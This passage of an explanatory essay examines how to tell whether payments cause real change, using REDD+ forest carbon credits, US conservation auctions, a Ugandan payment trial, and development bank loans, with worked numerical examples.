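Suppose a project area lost 10, 20 and 30 hectares in the three years before the project. Area A lost 20, 30 and 40 in those years, and area B lost 0, 10 and 20. Half of A plus half of B matches the project exactly. If A then loses 60 hectares in the next year and B loses 30, the baseline is 45. A project area that lost 35 hectares would have saved 10. In general:

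baseline in year t = w₁ × loss in area 1 + w₂ × loss in area 2 + …

The weights, w, can't be negative and must add up to one. A computer picks the weights that best reproduce the project area's past forest loss and other traits.

This assumes that a blend that tracked the project area before will keep tracking it. A long record of close agreement makes that more believable, because any unseen difference that mattered would probably have shown up. But with three years of data and hundreds of candidate areas, some blend will fit by luck. A close fit also provides little evidence about a threat that hadn't yet arrived, such as a logging company about to start work.

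All these methods also fail if the project affects the comparison areas. Suppose a project stops loggers from clearing 100 hectares, and they clear 100 hectares of the comparison area instead. The project area has lost 100 hectares less and the comparison area 100 more, so the project seems to have saved 200 hectares when it has saved none. Carbon traders call this leakage. Swinfield and colleagues leave out land within 5 kilometres of any project, which should avoid the problem when loggers move to nearby land, but won't when a rise in timber prices encourages logging across the country.

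Projects must deduct leakage from their credits, but they estimate it themselves. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 75 projects, which deducted an average of 2.6% for people moving elsewhere and 4.4% for changes in the market. A separate review of forestry found average leakage of about 40%, with estimates ranging from below zero to 100%.

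### Six per cent of the credits

In 2020, West and colleagues used synthetic controls to check 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon and found only one whose baseline followed a similar trend to its control. They then extended the work to Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia. For each project, they placed 1,000 circles of the same area as the project at random across its country, and kept those that were losing forest at a similar rate to the land within 10 kilometres of the project. They combined these circles into a synthetic control using satellite data from 2001 onwards.

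Twenty-six sites remained after those with poor comparisons were discarded, and six of them showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. These six included half of the Peruvian sites but none of the African ones.

They also estimated average effects with a generalised synthetic control. This resembles difference-in-differences, but it lets sites respond differently to the same outside events, so a rise in crop prices can double the clearing in one place and barely affect another. The table shows the results for two ways of choosing the comparison areas, in hectares per year for an average project:

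| Region | Loss prevented, first set of comparison areas | Loss prevented, second set | Loss in the projects' own baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 686 | 1,269 | 3,661 |
| Colombia | 49 | 137 | 2,550 |
| The three African countries | 412 | 258 | 2,700 |

Only the Peruvian estimate of 1,269 is clearly larger than chance could produce. Changing the comparison areas nearly doubles the estimate for Peru and cuts the African one by more than a third, but all six estimates are far below the baselines.

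Eighteen projects published enough information to convert avoided deforestation into credits. They had expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020, but West and colleagues could support only 5.5 million, or 6.2%. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their own emissions. The figures changed little in the peer-reviewed version, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reported that about 94% of the credits did not represent real reductions.

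The 6.2% figure comes from counting every project without a statistically significant effect as having saved nothing, so it can miss small effects. An earlier matching study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found that project sites lost 0.2% of their forest a year, compared with 0.4% in matched areas, a statistically significant difference. West and colleagues note that their estimates for Peru and Africa were about the same size, but they had far fewer units to compare, which may be why most of their estimates were not significant.

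### The dispute over the comparison areas

Verra, whose rules the projects had followed, replied within days. Its *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) objects that the synthetic controls could be wrong instead of the developers' baselines. Some controls were hundreds of kilometres from the project, and two consisted of a single circle. Verra also argues that its own rules make comparison difficult. A site must be completely forested when its project begins, so its past loss is close to zero even if loggers are approaching. A synthetic control that matches this record may consist of forest nobody threatens. To address this, West and colleagues had matched on the surrounding land, but that works only if nearby deforestation predicts future deforestation at the site well. *Response to West et al. (2023)*, by the forest project developer Permian Global, adds that the study left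 out projects that stop planned clearing.

The most detailed criticism came from Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Mitchard works for the company Space Intelligence and the University of Edinburgh, and one of his co-authors belongs to a Verra advisory group. They checked the four circles used as a comparison for one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Three were mostly savanna, and the fourth was more than 600 kilometres away. The project existed to stop a logging concession from becoming active, but none of the circles was in a logging concession.

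West and colleagues had tested their controls by fitting them to the first half of the years before each project and checking them against the second half. A control passed if its forest loss differed from the project's by no more than 0.5% of the project's total area. If a project had lost 0.3% of its forest area, its control could therefore pass after losing more than twice as much. Mitchard and colleagues required the gap to stay below a fifth of the project's actual loss, and the error in the second half to be less than five times the error in the first. Of 30 sites, 24 failed at least one of these tests. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one step from the procedure for choosing circles, the result reversed for seven sites. One Colombian project went from saving 7,000 hectares to losing 2,500 more than its control.

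Mitchard and colleagues also object to the satellite data. Let R_d be the share of real clearing that the satellite detects, and R_f the share of standing forest that it wrongly marks as cleared. Then:

measured difference = true difference × (R_d − R_f)

One study estimated that, in the drier parts of Africa, satellite data record 19% of deforested land as lost (R_d = 0.19) and wrongly record 8% of intact forest as lost (R_f = 0.08). Suppose one forest of 10,000 hectares loses 1,000 hectares and another of the same size loses none. The satellite data would show losses of 910 and 800 hectares, a difference of 110 instead of 1,000. In wet forests, the data would understate the difference by only about 17%.

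Applying the dry-forest correction to the African projects would raise their average effect from about 16% of the baseline loss to well over 100%. The projects would then have saved more forest than their own developers thought was in danger, which is hard to believe. Mitchard and colleagues also found calculation errors, including the use of the number of credits that projects had forecast instead of the smaller number they received. Correcting these errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%.

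These criticisms seriously weaken the results for individual projects. I would not use one of these synthetic controls to decide how many credits a particular forest should receive.

They weaken the overall finding less, because other researchers reached similar conclusions with different data and comparison areas. Swinfield and colleagues, who include West, combined six evaluations of 44 projects. In 36 of them the average estimate showed some reduction in deforestation, though only 12 of the reductions were statistically significant. In total, the projects claimed to have prevented 10.7 times as much deforestation as the evaluations supported, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 26.5. A few very large projects account for much of this excess, and without the nine largest the ratio was about four. Three projects prevented more deforestation than they claimed.

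*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the six evaluations and covered 52 projects in 12 countries. Only 19% of the projects met their reported targets, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*.

Swinfield and colleagues also checked whether global satellite data miss clearing that the projects' own maps detect. In 36 project areas, the global data showed more loss, with a median of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17% in the projects' maps. The check is useful but incomplete. It used a different satellite dataset from the one Mitchard and colleagues criticise, and that dataset covers only humid forests, where the errors are smaller. They also couldn't check the reference regions, because the projects hadn't published the losses there.

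The reference regions look like part of the problem. One project in Peru had a reference region next to it, but people could reach the region in 14 hours on average, compared with 26 for the project. The region also had less forest to begin with. Across 17 projects, the reference regions were easier to reach and less forested than the project sites, so a developer could expect more clearing in them.

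### Looking for an effect where there is none

A placebo test applies a method to places with no project, where the true effect is zero. Any effect the method estimates there is an error, and the size of the error shows how far to trust the method elsewhere.

West and colleagues used placebos to judge whether an individual project's result could be chance. They treated each of the project's comparison areas as a project, built a synthetic control for it and recorded the gap between the two. If a project appeared to save 400 hectares but the placebos typically showed gaps of 500 in either direction, the project's result could easily be chance. They counted a project as successful only if its gap fell outside the range that contained 95% of the placebo results.

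Placebos can also show which method is most accurate. In *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025) chose 27 areas of tropical forest that resembled real projects in size and remoteness. They pretended that a project had begun in each area in 2011, used four methods to estimate forest loss over the next ten years, and compared the estimates with the actual loss.

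Three of the methods used only information from before 2011. One projected the placebo area's own past loss forward, and another did the same with the past loss of similar forest in the region. The third found forest that, ten years earlier, had looked like the placebo area, and assumed the area would follow the same pattern of loss. The fourth method matched squares as described above and measured their loss after 2011.

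| Method | Average error, in percentage points a year | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the area's own past | 0.90 | 13% |
| Forecast from the region's past | 0.88 | 50% |
| Forecast from forest ten years ahead | 0.77 | 51% |
| Matching, measured afterwards | 0.48 | 85% |

Matching afterwards was clearly more accurate, but its errors were still large. For the 100,000-hectare project in the first example, an error of 0.48 percentage points is 480 hectares a year, or 192,000 credits, nearly as many as the project received in total. A buyer could reduce the risk by spreading purchases over many projects, since some errors would cancel out.

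Some of the error would not cancel, because matching also overestimated the loss by about 0.3 points a year on average. A typical placebo area would therefore earn credits even though it had no project. A similar matching method put the median saving in Swinfield and colleagues' group of 17 projects at only 0.18 points a year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the placebo areas may have been losing forest faster than the projects, which would make their errors larger. But if the bias also affects estimates for real projects, they achieved even less than the matching studies suggest, and the evidence that most of them reduced deforestation is weaker than it looks.

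All three forecasts underestimated forest loss on average, so a developer who used them would have received too few credits. This suggests that forecasting alone doesn't explain why real projects received too many. Rau and colleagues applied the same rules everywhere and had no credits to sell, whereas developers could choose their method and reference region.

Newer REDD+ rules take away some of that choice. Independent data providers calculate the average forest loss across a state or country over five or six years, and projects inside it share that baseline. The baseline is still a forecast, though, and governments may be more willing to join when they expect deforestation to fall. Rau and colleagues argue that regulators could switch to matching without delaying payment, because developers already have to wait for someone to measure the forest. But investors would know less about how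 many credits to expect.

Self-selection can still bias a method that does well on every placebo, because researchers picked the 27 areas, while owners and developers pick the real projects. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues tried to put a limit on this problem. They found that an unmeasured trait would have to matter several times more than the strongest trait they had measured to overturn the evidence of over-crediting.

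### What a comparison needs

Comparison methods need many untreated units that resemble the treated one, and an outcome measured the same way in all of them. Forests meet both conditions unusually well. Researchers can draw on thousands of unprotected patches in the same country, and satellites have photographed them for decades, regardless of who owns them. However, a change in the satellites and software made small clearings easier to detect after 2012, which could make two forests that had seemed identical look different. A good comparison also needs a long record from before the project, untreated units that the project doesn't affect, and some understanding of why certain owners joined.

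The effect of an AI safety law would be much harder to measure in this way, because there are few companies to compare and a law that binds one may well affect the others. Safety work also has no independent record comparable to satellite images of forests, so the evaluator would depend on each company's own definition of safety spending. Even a rough comparison would require the companies to agree on a definition and start reporting under it several years before the law passed.

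## Paying landowners to conserve

Governments also pay landowners to leave fields unfarmed or trees standing. Some of these programmes use a score or a lottery to decide whom to pay, which gives researchers a comparison group they would otherwise have to construct with matching or synthetic controls.

The payer needs a comparison because only the landowner knows whether she was going to farm the land. Most government purchases don't have this problem. As Harvard economist Anna Russo points out in the Harvard Environmental Economics Program's *Environmental Insights Episode #5, 2025*, a local government buying a bridge doesn't worry that the bridge would get built anyway. But many fields go unfarmed without anyone paying for them, and their owners would gladly take the money.

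### Why the wrong people sign up first

Suppose a government offers $70 an acre each year to anyone who stops growing crops, and five owners have 100 acres each. An owner's cost is the smallest payment she would accept. Even an owner who wasn't going to farm has some cost, because the contract brings paperwork and inspections and keeps her from going back to farming for ten years.

| Owner | Cost per acre | Plan without the payment | Accepts $70? | Additional? |
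|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $10 | Leave unfarmed | Yes | No |
| Bob | $20 | Leave unfarmed | Yes | No |
| Carla | $40 | Leave unfarmed | Yes | No |
| Dan | $60 | Grow crops | Yes | Yes |
| Ellen | $120 | Grow crops | No | – |

Four owners sign up, but only Dan would have farmed without the payment, so 25% of the contracts are additional. The government spends $28,000 a year to conserve 100 additional acres, or $280 per additional acre. Two of the five owners were planning to farm, so contracts handed out at random would have been 40% additional on average, and self-selection accounts for the drop from 40% to 25%.

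Lowering the offer to $50 an acre makes things worse. Dan drops out, leaving only Ann, Bob and Carla, who would have conserved anyway, so the government gets no additional conservation for its money. Economists call this adverse selection. Raising the offer to $120 brings in Ellen and lifts the additional share to 40%, but each additional acre then costs $300.

Whether a contract is worth having depends on what it changes and what it costs the owner:

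surplus = B × (1 − a) − c

B is the benefit to society of an unfarmed acre, c is the owner's cost, and a is 1 if she would have left the land unfarmed anyway and 0 if not. The payment cancels out because it only moves money from taxpayers to owners. If B is $100, society gains $40 an acre from Dan's contract but loses $10, $20 and $40 on the other three, for a total loss of $30. No flat payment can attract Dan without also attracting Ann, Bob and Carla, so the government would do better to offer nothing. If B were $150, the same four contracts would gain $20, and the programme would be worth running despite the losses on the other three.

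### Winners and losers by a few points

*Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets* (Aspelund and Russo, 2024) looks for adverse selection in the Conservation Reserve Program (CRP). Under the CRP, the US Department of Agriculture pays landowners $1.6–1.8 billion a year to take cropland out of production, usually for ten years.

Owners compete for CRP contracts in an auction. Each bidder names a rent and offers to plant grass or trees, create wildlife habitat, or do other conservation work. The department gives more points for fragile land, more valuable conservation work and lower rents, then accepts the highest scores until it reaches an acreage limit set by Congress. To keep out people who have already given up farming the land, it requires a history of growing crops there, unless the owner is renewing an old contract. It then scores offers as if all the land would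 otherwise grow crops.

Nobody knows the winning score when they bid, so it is largely luck whether an owner finishes just above or just below it. The narrow losers therefore show what the narrow winners would have done without a contract:

effect at the cut-off = share of land cropped just above − share cropped just below

Economists have studied tax credits in the same way.

Aspelund and Russo combined seven auctions held between 2009 and 2021 and used satellite data to see which land grew crops afterwards. Bidders who narrowly won cropped about eight percentage points less of their land than bidders who narrowly lost. A typical bidder offers about a third of their land, so the gap would have been roughly four times as large if every contract had changed what the owner did. Depending on the data and method, they estimate that between 21% and 31% of the contracts at the cut-off were additional,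 meaning that they changed what the owner did, with an average of 26%. These figures come from the January 2024 draft. The abstract on Aspelund's website for the version forthcoming in the *American Economic Review* still says that three-quarters of the winners at the cut-off are not additional.

This comparison would fail if bidders could aim for the winning score, because the owners just above it would then be better informed than those just below. But scores don't bunch there, and the two groups cropped the same share of their land before the auctions. Farmers' reports to the department give similar results to the satellite data. Aspelund and Russo also inspected aerial photographs of more than 1,000 fields under contract and found nobody breaking the rules. Winners didn't make up for the lost cropland by ploughing other fields.

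The 26% applies only to owners near the cut-off. Across the seven auctions, 81% of bidders won, many by a wide margin. Aspelund and Russo's model suggests that these clear winners were more likely than the marginal ones to have conserved their land without payment, so the share for the whole programme may be lower. Some of the money may be wasted on renewals, because 70% of bidders already had land in the programme and might not have gone back to farming it.

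The losing bidders also provide direct evidence of adverse selection. In the 2016 auction the department turned down 82% of bidders, and Aspelund and Russo could see what those bidders later did with the exact fields they had offered. Owners who had asked for higher rents were more likely to grow crops there, as Dan and Ellen would be, and so were owners with better soil. Owners who had offered to plant or maintain trees were especially likely to leave the land unfarmed anyway.

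### Scoring for additionality

The department already knows how good each owner's soil is and what each has offered to plant, so it could use both to predict who is additional. Aspelund and Russo simulated an auction that does this. They estimate that the existing auction produces a surplus of $126 million each time, after subtracting owners' costs, and that three changes would add $284 million:

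| Change | Extra surplus per auction |
|---|---|
| Change the points for each kind of conservation work | $128m |
| Change the points for types of land, and add points for predicted additionality | $46m |
| Accept fewer contracts | $110m |

The new auction would also set each winner's payment using the other bids, so that nobody gained by overstating their costs. Economists generally like this design, but on its own it would do slightly worse than the existing auction. It is better at finding the cheapest owners, who are often the ones most likely to have conserved their land without payment.

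Even with all the changes, the auction would close only 41% of the gap between the existing auction and the best possible choice of contracts. Part of the remaining gap comes from things only the owners know. The simulated scoring also deliberately leaves out some useful evidence, such as recent land use. This helps predict what an owner will do next, but if it earned points, owners could plough up a field to improve their score.

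The dollar figures are less certain than the 26% because they depend on published estimates of what an unfarmed acre is worth, and on the assumption that owners who don't bid now would still not bid. Russo said in 2025 that she had discussed possible changes to the scoring with the department.

### A lottery in Uganda

With a cut-off, researchers have to argue that luck separated the winners from the losers, but a lottery ensures that it did. In *Cash for carbon*, Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 60 of 121 Ugandan villages to a two-year programme that offered forest owners 70,000 Ugandan shillings a year for each hectare they conserved. The other 61 villages received no offer.

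Satellite images showed that tree cover fell by 4.2% in the villages with payments and by 9.1% in the villages without them. The payments therefore prevented a little over half of the loss. Jayachandran and colleagues found no evidence that owners had moved their tree-cutting to nearby land.

Self-selection still happens in a trial like this, because owners could refuse the offer and those who never meant to cut down their trees had the most reason to accept. But the trial compares whole villages, including the owners who refused, and the lottery gives both groups of villages about the same mix of owners. Comparing only the owners who joined with those who didn't would bias the result.

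For every 1,000 hectares of trees in the paid villages, about 909 would have survived without the payments, 49 survived because of them and 42 were lost despite them. So only about 5% of the surviving trees were additional. Even with that small share, Jayachandran and colleagues estimated that the programme's benefit exceeded its cost, at $1.11 against $0.46 for each tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air. Both sums are small partly because they are for delaying emissions. Owners may cut down the trees once the payments stop, so the $0.46 isn't comparable with the price of storing a tonne permanently.

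### Which owners changed their minds?

Suppose 100 owners in the paid villages and 100 in the others each have a hectare of trees, and four paid owners and nine unpaid ones clear their land. The unpaid group gives a good estimate of how many paid owners would have cleared their land without the money, so the payments saved about five hectares. But the trial doesn't show which five of the 96 paid owners who kept their trees would otherwise have cut them down.

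The money may not have persuaded exactly five owners. The average would be the same if it persuaded seven to keep their trees while two others spent it on chainsaws and cleared land they would have left alone. A larger trial would measure that average more precisely, but it couldn't show what the same owner would do both with and without the offer, which is Holland's problem.

Aspelund and Russo get closer than this for the landowners who lost the 2016 auction. They saw what each loser did without a contract, and they can assume she would have complied with one, since everyone else seems to. For each winner, they saw only that she complied, so a government deciding whether it wasted money on a particular winner still has to guess from the averages for similar owners.

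### Letting owners choose their own terms

*Asymmetric information and contract design for payments for environmental services* lists three ways for a payer to cope with knowing less than landowners do: use traits it can observe, hold an auction, or offer several contracts and see which one each owner picks. The redesigned CRP auction combines the first two.

In *The additionality problem with offsets*, Mason and Plantinga (2013) designed a menu of this kind for forests. Plantinga's slides describe each contract as a payment per acre combined with a clawback, a fixed sum that the owner hands back.

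A landowner knows roughly how much forest she would keep without payment, but the government knows only the range of possibilities. Plantinga's slides give a range of 1% to 48.5% for the future share of forest on the best farmland in Alabama.

The next premise is that an owner with a lot of forest gains more from a high payment per acre than an owner with little, so she will accept a bigger clawback to get it. For example, suppose a farmer and a forester each own 100 acres. Without any payment, the farmer would keep 20 acres of forest and the forester would keep 80. Each would lose $1 a year in farm profit on the first extra acre of forest, $3 on the second, $5 on the third and so on. Each will therefore add 10 acres if the government pays $20 an acre, 15 if it pays $30 and 20 if it pays $40.

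With a flat payment of $30, the farmer ends up with 35 acres of forest and the forester with 95. The government pays for all 130 acres, which costs $3,900 a year, but only 30 acres are additional. Now suppose it offers two contracts instead:

| Contract | Farmer's gain | Forester's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $20 an acre, with a $450 clawback | $50 | $1,250 |
| $40 an acre, with a $2,300 clawback | −$1,100 | $1,300 |

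Under the first contract, for example, the farmer has 30 acres of forest and receives $600. She hands back $450 and gives up $100 in farm profit, which leaves her $50 better off.

If each owner picks the contract that leaves her better off, the farmer takes the first and the forester takes the second. The government again gets 30 additional acres, 10 from the farmer and 20 from the forester, but now pays only $1,850. It also learns from the forester's choice that she would have kept 80 acres anyway.

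The government is still overpaying the forester. If it had known about the 80 acres from the start, it could have paid her almost $3,600 less and she would still have signed. But if her own contract left her with less than $1,250, she would choose the farmer's contract instead.

In *Contracting for Impure Public Goods* (2011), the working-paper version, Mason and Plantinga simulated their contracts using a statistical model of how Americans use land. To add 50 million acres of forest, the government would spend about $4 billion a year less with the contracts than with a flat subsidy, a saving of about $80 a year for each added acre.

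A menu like this works best with many participants. The government has to set the terms before it knows which owners are farmers and which are foresters, so it needs a good idea of how many there are of each and what extra forest costs them. It can estimate this from past land use when there are thousands of owners, and mistakes about individuals matter little. If the participants were half a dozen AI companies, a wrong guess about one could eliminate the saving.

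It also works only if owners' plans stay fairly stable. If crop prices double a year after the forester signs, she might have kept only 30 acres of forest without the contract, so her choice is no longer good evidence of what she would have done unpaid. An AI company's plans can change that much after a single funding round.

The government also has to commit to the terms. Once the forester has revealed that she would keep 80 acres anyway, the government will be tempted to raise her clawback when the contract comes up for renewal. If she expects this, she may take the farmer's contract from the start. An AI company would have the same reason to hide that it would have paid for safety work itself, if the funder might respond by cutting next year's grant.

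## Loans by development banks

Aspelund and Russo could study farmland because the auctions let them compare bidders who narrowly lost with bidders who narrowly won. Development banks have no such comparison group because they negotiate privately with one company at a time, so for each loan they have to judge whether a commercial lender would have made it instead.

Governments own development banks and use them to finance projects in poorer countries. Some banks, like the World Bank, belong to many governments, while others, like British International Investment, belong to one. Many lend to private firms or buy shares in them, as well as lending to governments. *The Elusive Quest for Additionality* (Carter, Van de Sijpe and Calel, 2021) puts investment by the institutions that back private projects at about $90 billion a year.

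Suppose a company in Tanzania wants $10m to build a shoe factory. A commercial bank would lend at 12%, but a development bank offers 9%, so the company takes the cheaper loan and saves $300,000 in the first year. Tanzania gets the same factory either way. The public has given money to the factory's owners, and a commercial bank has lost a customer in a country where the development bank is supposed to help private finance grow. This is crowding out, and most development banks' charters forbid it. The wording has barely changed since 1956, according to *Additionality* (Kilpatrick, 2020), a review for the Evaluation Cooperation Group, which brings together the banks' evaluation offices.

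The rule leaves the banks a narrow range of projects to fund. Their owners usually expect them to cover their own costs, so they need projects that can repay a loan but can't get one from a commercial lender. Such projects exist. A local bank that depends on short-term deposits can't safely lend for 15 years, and a foreign one may fear that the government will seize the factory.

Crowding out would do less harm if the commercial bank then lent its $10m to another project that could not get money elsewhere. Carter and colleagues accept that this can happen, but think good projects are usually scarcer than money.

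### What the banks accept as evidence

In 2017 the finance ministers of the G7 countries asked the banks to agree on a common approach. The framework the banks published the next year (Multilateral Development Banks, 2018) requires every project with a private firm to be additional in at least one of two ways. Financial additionality means the bank provides money the firm couldn't get from the market on reasonable terms. Non-financial additionality means the bank contributes something else, such as advice, stricter environmental standards or some protection from a hostile government. Either kind can count if it causes a project to happen, to happen sooner or to be better designed.

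The framework lists the evidence that a bank can use. All of it is relevant, but a loan can come with any of it and still displace a private one:

| Claim | Accepted evidence | Why the loan might not be additional |
|---|---|---|
| Local banks don't offer such long loans | A comparison with their terms | The firm would have managed with a shorter loan |
| The firm can't borrow elsewhere | Its failure to raise money, checked against what the bank knows of the market | It asked the wrong lenders |
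| The bank's support is valuable | The firm's willingness to pay for it | The firm would have settled for a plainer private loan |
| The bank brings in private investors | The investors' insistence that the bank take part | They would have dropped the condition if the bank had declined |

Carter and colleagues make the point about long loans, and they also explain why a high price is weak evidence that a loan made an investment happen. Some development banks charge more than commercial lenders, reasoning that a firm wouldn't pay extra for nothing. But the firm may be paying for the political protection that comes with the loan, and it might have built the factory without that protection.

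The banks also report how much private money they have "mobilised". If a development bank leads a group of lenders and puts in $20m while private lenders put in $80m, the development banks' joint method counts the whole $80m as mobilised. This assumes that the private lenders would otherwise have lent nothing, so Carter and colleagues describe such methods as asserting additionality instead of assessing it. Kilpatrick also notes that private lenders are easiest to bring in when they are already keen to lend.

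The team proposing a loan has to show that the loan is additional. Other staff check the team's case, managers report it to the board when the loan comes up for approval, and the bank's evaluation office may review it years later. The evaluators are independent of the managers, but everyone involved works for the bank or represents its owners. The team knows the project best, but Carter and colleagues point out that its members' pay may depend partly on how much they lend.

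### What donors must tell the OECD

Rich countries also need to show additionality to count these investments as foreign aid. A committee of donor governments at the OECD sets the rules. The OECD's *Private Sector Instruments* (2023), the decision that tightened them, called members' earlier reporting on additionality "incomplete and unconvincing".

The version now in force is the OECD's *Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System* (2026). An investment must have either financial additionality or "value additionality", which is close to what the banks call non-financial additionality. It must also have "development additionality", meaning that the donor intends it to bring benefits that would not have occurred without the partnership. For each investment, the donor states the development objective and picks one or more codes, such as "targets underserved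 geographies", from a list. The donor must write a separate explanation only if it claims no financial additionality or picks "other".

OECD staff compare these answers with the project's description and can ask for documents. Starting with the 2026 reports on 2025 investments, a donor that leaves out essential information has three months to supply it or justify the omission. If it does neither, the OECD reduces the donor's aid figure. This gives donors an incentive to fill in the form but does little to make the answers true, because the donor is describing its own assessment. At members' request, the 2023 text dropped the word "clearly" from a requirement to "clearly demonstrate" additionality. The committee will review the definition in 2030.

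In April 2025, *Making additionality count*, by the campaign group Publish What You Fund, examined the first data under the new rules, for investments made in 2023. It found that only the Austrian, Swedish, Norwegian and Canadian institutions had supplied everything required. The Belgian and Finnish institutions had left the additionality fields empty, and British International Investment had used its own codes. Some explanations stopped mid-sentence. Donors could still use the old rules for some investments at the time, so these gaps may since have closed.

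Swedfund, Sweden's development bank, complied fully and labelled all its investments as targeting underserved geographies. The label may well be accurate in every case, but because it applies to all the investments, it can't be used to tell the additional ones from the rest.

### Testing the statistics on invented data

Researchers could check whether a country's total investment rises when development banks put more money in, without relying on the paperwork. Carter and colleagues tested this method on simulated data for which they knew the true effect. A lottery like the one in Uganda would be better, but the average European deal is worth about $9m and both sides spend heavily on preparing it, so banks are unlikely to assign such loans at random.

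In the simulation, each of 90 countries produces 50 possible projects a year for 20 years. Investors can see each project's expected return, but researchers see only a rough proxy built from facts such as the sector and the managers' record. Each country has poor, middling or good prospects, and these sometimes change. Private investors will fund any project with an expected return above 2, on an arbitrary scale. About 8% of projects meet that threshold in countries with poor prospects, half in those with middling prospects and 92% in those with good prospects.

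The development banks choose projects first, and private investors then fund any remaining project with a return above 2. In one version, the development banks also require returns above 2, so private investors would have funded all of the banks' projects anyway, and none of the banks' investment is additional. In the other, the banks fund only projects with returns between 0 and 2, which private investors would reject, so all of the banks' investment is additional.

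The researcher then estimates this equation:

total investment = β × development bank investment + effect of project quality + other factors

If β is 1, each extra dollar from a development bank raises total investment by a dollar. If β is 0, it replaces a private dollar. A β above 1 would mean that the banks attract private money that would otherwise have stayed away. Carter and colleagues simulated each version 1,000 times, and ordinary regression gave these average estimates:

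| What the researcher knows about average project quality | Estimate when the true β is 0 | Estimate when the true β is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.50 | −2.36 |
| A rough measure | 2.00 | −0.51 |
| A better measure | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| The exact average of the proxy | 0.21 | 0.75 |

The estimates in the first two rows are misleading. When useless banks want the same projects as private investors, both invest more in a country with many good projects, so the banks look very effective. When effective banks want only projects that private investors reject, they invest less in that country just as private investment rises, so they seem to drive it away. Even with the exact average, the researcher would reject the right answer in all 1,000 simulations.

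A fixed-effects regression removes permanent differences between countries. But without a measure of quality it still gives 3.03 and −1.79, because prospects also change within a country over time.

A more sophisticated method, the supply-push instrument, looks for changes in lending that are unrelated to the borrower. When a development bank's budget grows because of a political decision at home, the countries it already favours get most of the increase, so the bank probably caused any extra investment there. In the version where the true β is 0, this method gave the right answer as long as budgets were independent of countries' prospects and those prospects changed only briefly. When budgets also grew in response to good projects in the favoured countries, the typical estimate rose to 0.12, or to 0.26 if each bank concentrated more heavily on its favourites. The estimate reached 8.43 when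 the overall budget shrank by about a tenth each year and changes in prospects lasted longer. Countries that started with good prospects then lost the most development bank money, and they were also the ones whose prospects could only get worse.

Carter and colleagues also tested system GMM, a method that uses past lending and investment to isolate the effect of current lending. It fails for a similar reason, since past lending partly reflects prospects that are still changing.

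Data on individual projects don't solve the problem either. Carter and colleagues simulated 1,200 projects funded by development banks, none of them additional, meaning that private investors would have funded them all otherwise. They then used the projects' characteristics to predict whether each would have had a private funder. This method wrongly classed 872 (73%) as additional, because the development banks had chosen first and taken most projects of that kind, which made it look as if private investors didn't want them.

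The simulation is much simpler than real lending. Each project has a single funder, and private investors never run out of money. The size of the errors depends on choices like these, so subtracting 3.50 from a real estimate would not reliably correct it. But it is hard to doubt that both kinds of investor respond to things about a project that researchers can't see, which is what causes the errors.

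### Putting a probability on one loan

Carter and colleagues conclude that banks should estimate the probability that a loan is additional instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Before looking at a loan, the bank would write down what it expects to find if the loan is additional, what it expects to find if it isn't, and how much weight each finding deserves. Social scientists call this method process tracing.

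Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50% chance that the loan for the shoe factory is additional. It then learns that two commercial lenders have refused the company. It believes that two such refusals turn up in 60% of additional deals and in 20% of the others. Out of 100 similar deals, 50 would be additional and 30 of those would come with refusals. The other 50 would include 10 with refusals. So 30 of the 40 deals with refusals are additional, which makes the new probability 75%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

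(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

Refusals are three times as common in additional deals as in other deals. Only that ratio affects the result, so refusal rates of 30% and 10% would have given the same answer. The starting probability matters just as much. If the bank had started at 20%, perhaps because Tanzanian banks often lend to shoe factories, the refusals would have raised the probability only to 43%. From 80%, they would have raised it to 92%.

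A bank can add more evidence in the same way, but it has to avoid counting the same fact twice. For example, both lenders may have refused because local banks never lend for more than five years and the factory needs a ten-year loan. In that case, the five-year limit is not a separate reason to think the loan is additional.

Estimating the 60% and the 20% is harder, because nobody knows for certain which past loans were additional, so nobody can count how many of them came with refusals. Both figures are informed guesses, so it makes sense to give a range. If refusals are between two and four times as common in additional deals, the probability that a loan is additional is between 67% and 80%. Carter and colleagues similarly imagine a bank telling its board that there is a 60–80% chance a project is additional. They also warn that there may be too little evidence about an investment to narrow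 the range much.

A probability is still more useful than a yes or no when a bank has to choose between loans. Carter and colleagues suggest this formula:

expected benefit = D + p × W

W is the value of the benefits that a private lender's loan would also have produced, such as jobs and taxes, so the bank can claim it only if its own loan is additional. D is the value of what the bank does differently, such as insisting on safer machinery, which counts either way. The probability that the loan is additional is p. If the shoe factory has a p of 75%, a W of $8m and a D of $1m, the expected benefit is $1m + 0.75 × $8m = $7m. A solar plant with a p of only 40%, a W of $20m and a D of $1m would have an expected benefit of $9m. A bank that approved only loans with a p above 50% would reject the solar plant, even though its expected benefit is higher.

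Carter was a research director at Britain's development finance institution when the paper came out, and the institution had recently begun to rate additionality on a scale. Such institutions have an interest in a method that lets them approve doubtful loans. But the method also makes them admit more, because a bank that gives each of 100 loans a 60% chance of being additional is conceding that about 40 of them would probably have gone ahead without it.

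### Refusals on request

The 75% figure assumes that the refusals are genuine, but the company that wants the cheap loan supplies them. It could ask a lender that never finances factories, or request a 20-year loan at an interest rate no bank would accept. It could also leave out a third lender that said yes, because firms don't have to tell a development bank about their talks with other lenders.

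Suppose some of the companies that don't have two genuine refusals arrange them, and that companies with additional and non-additional projects are equally likely to do this:

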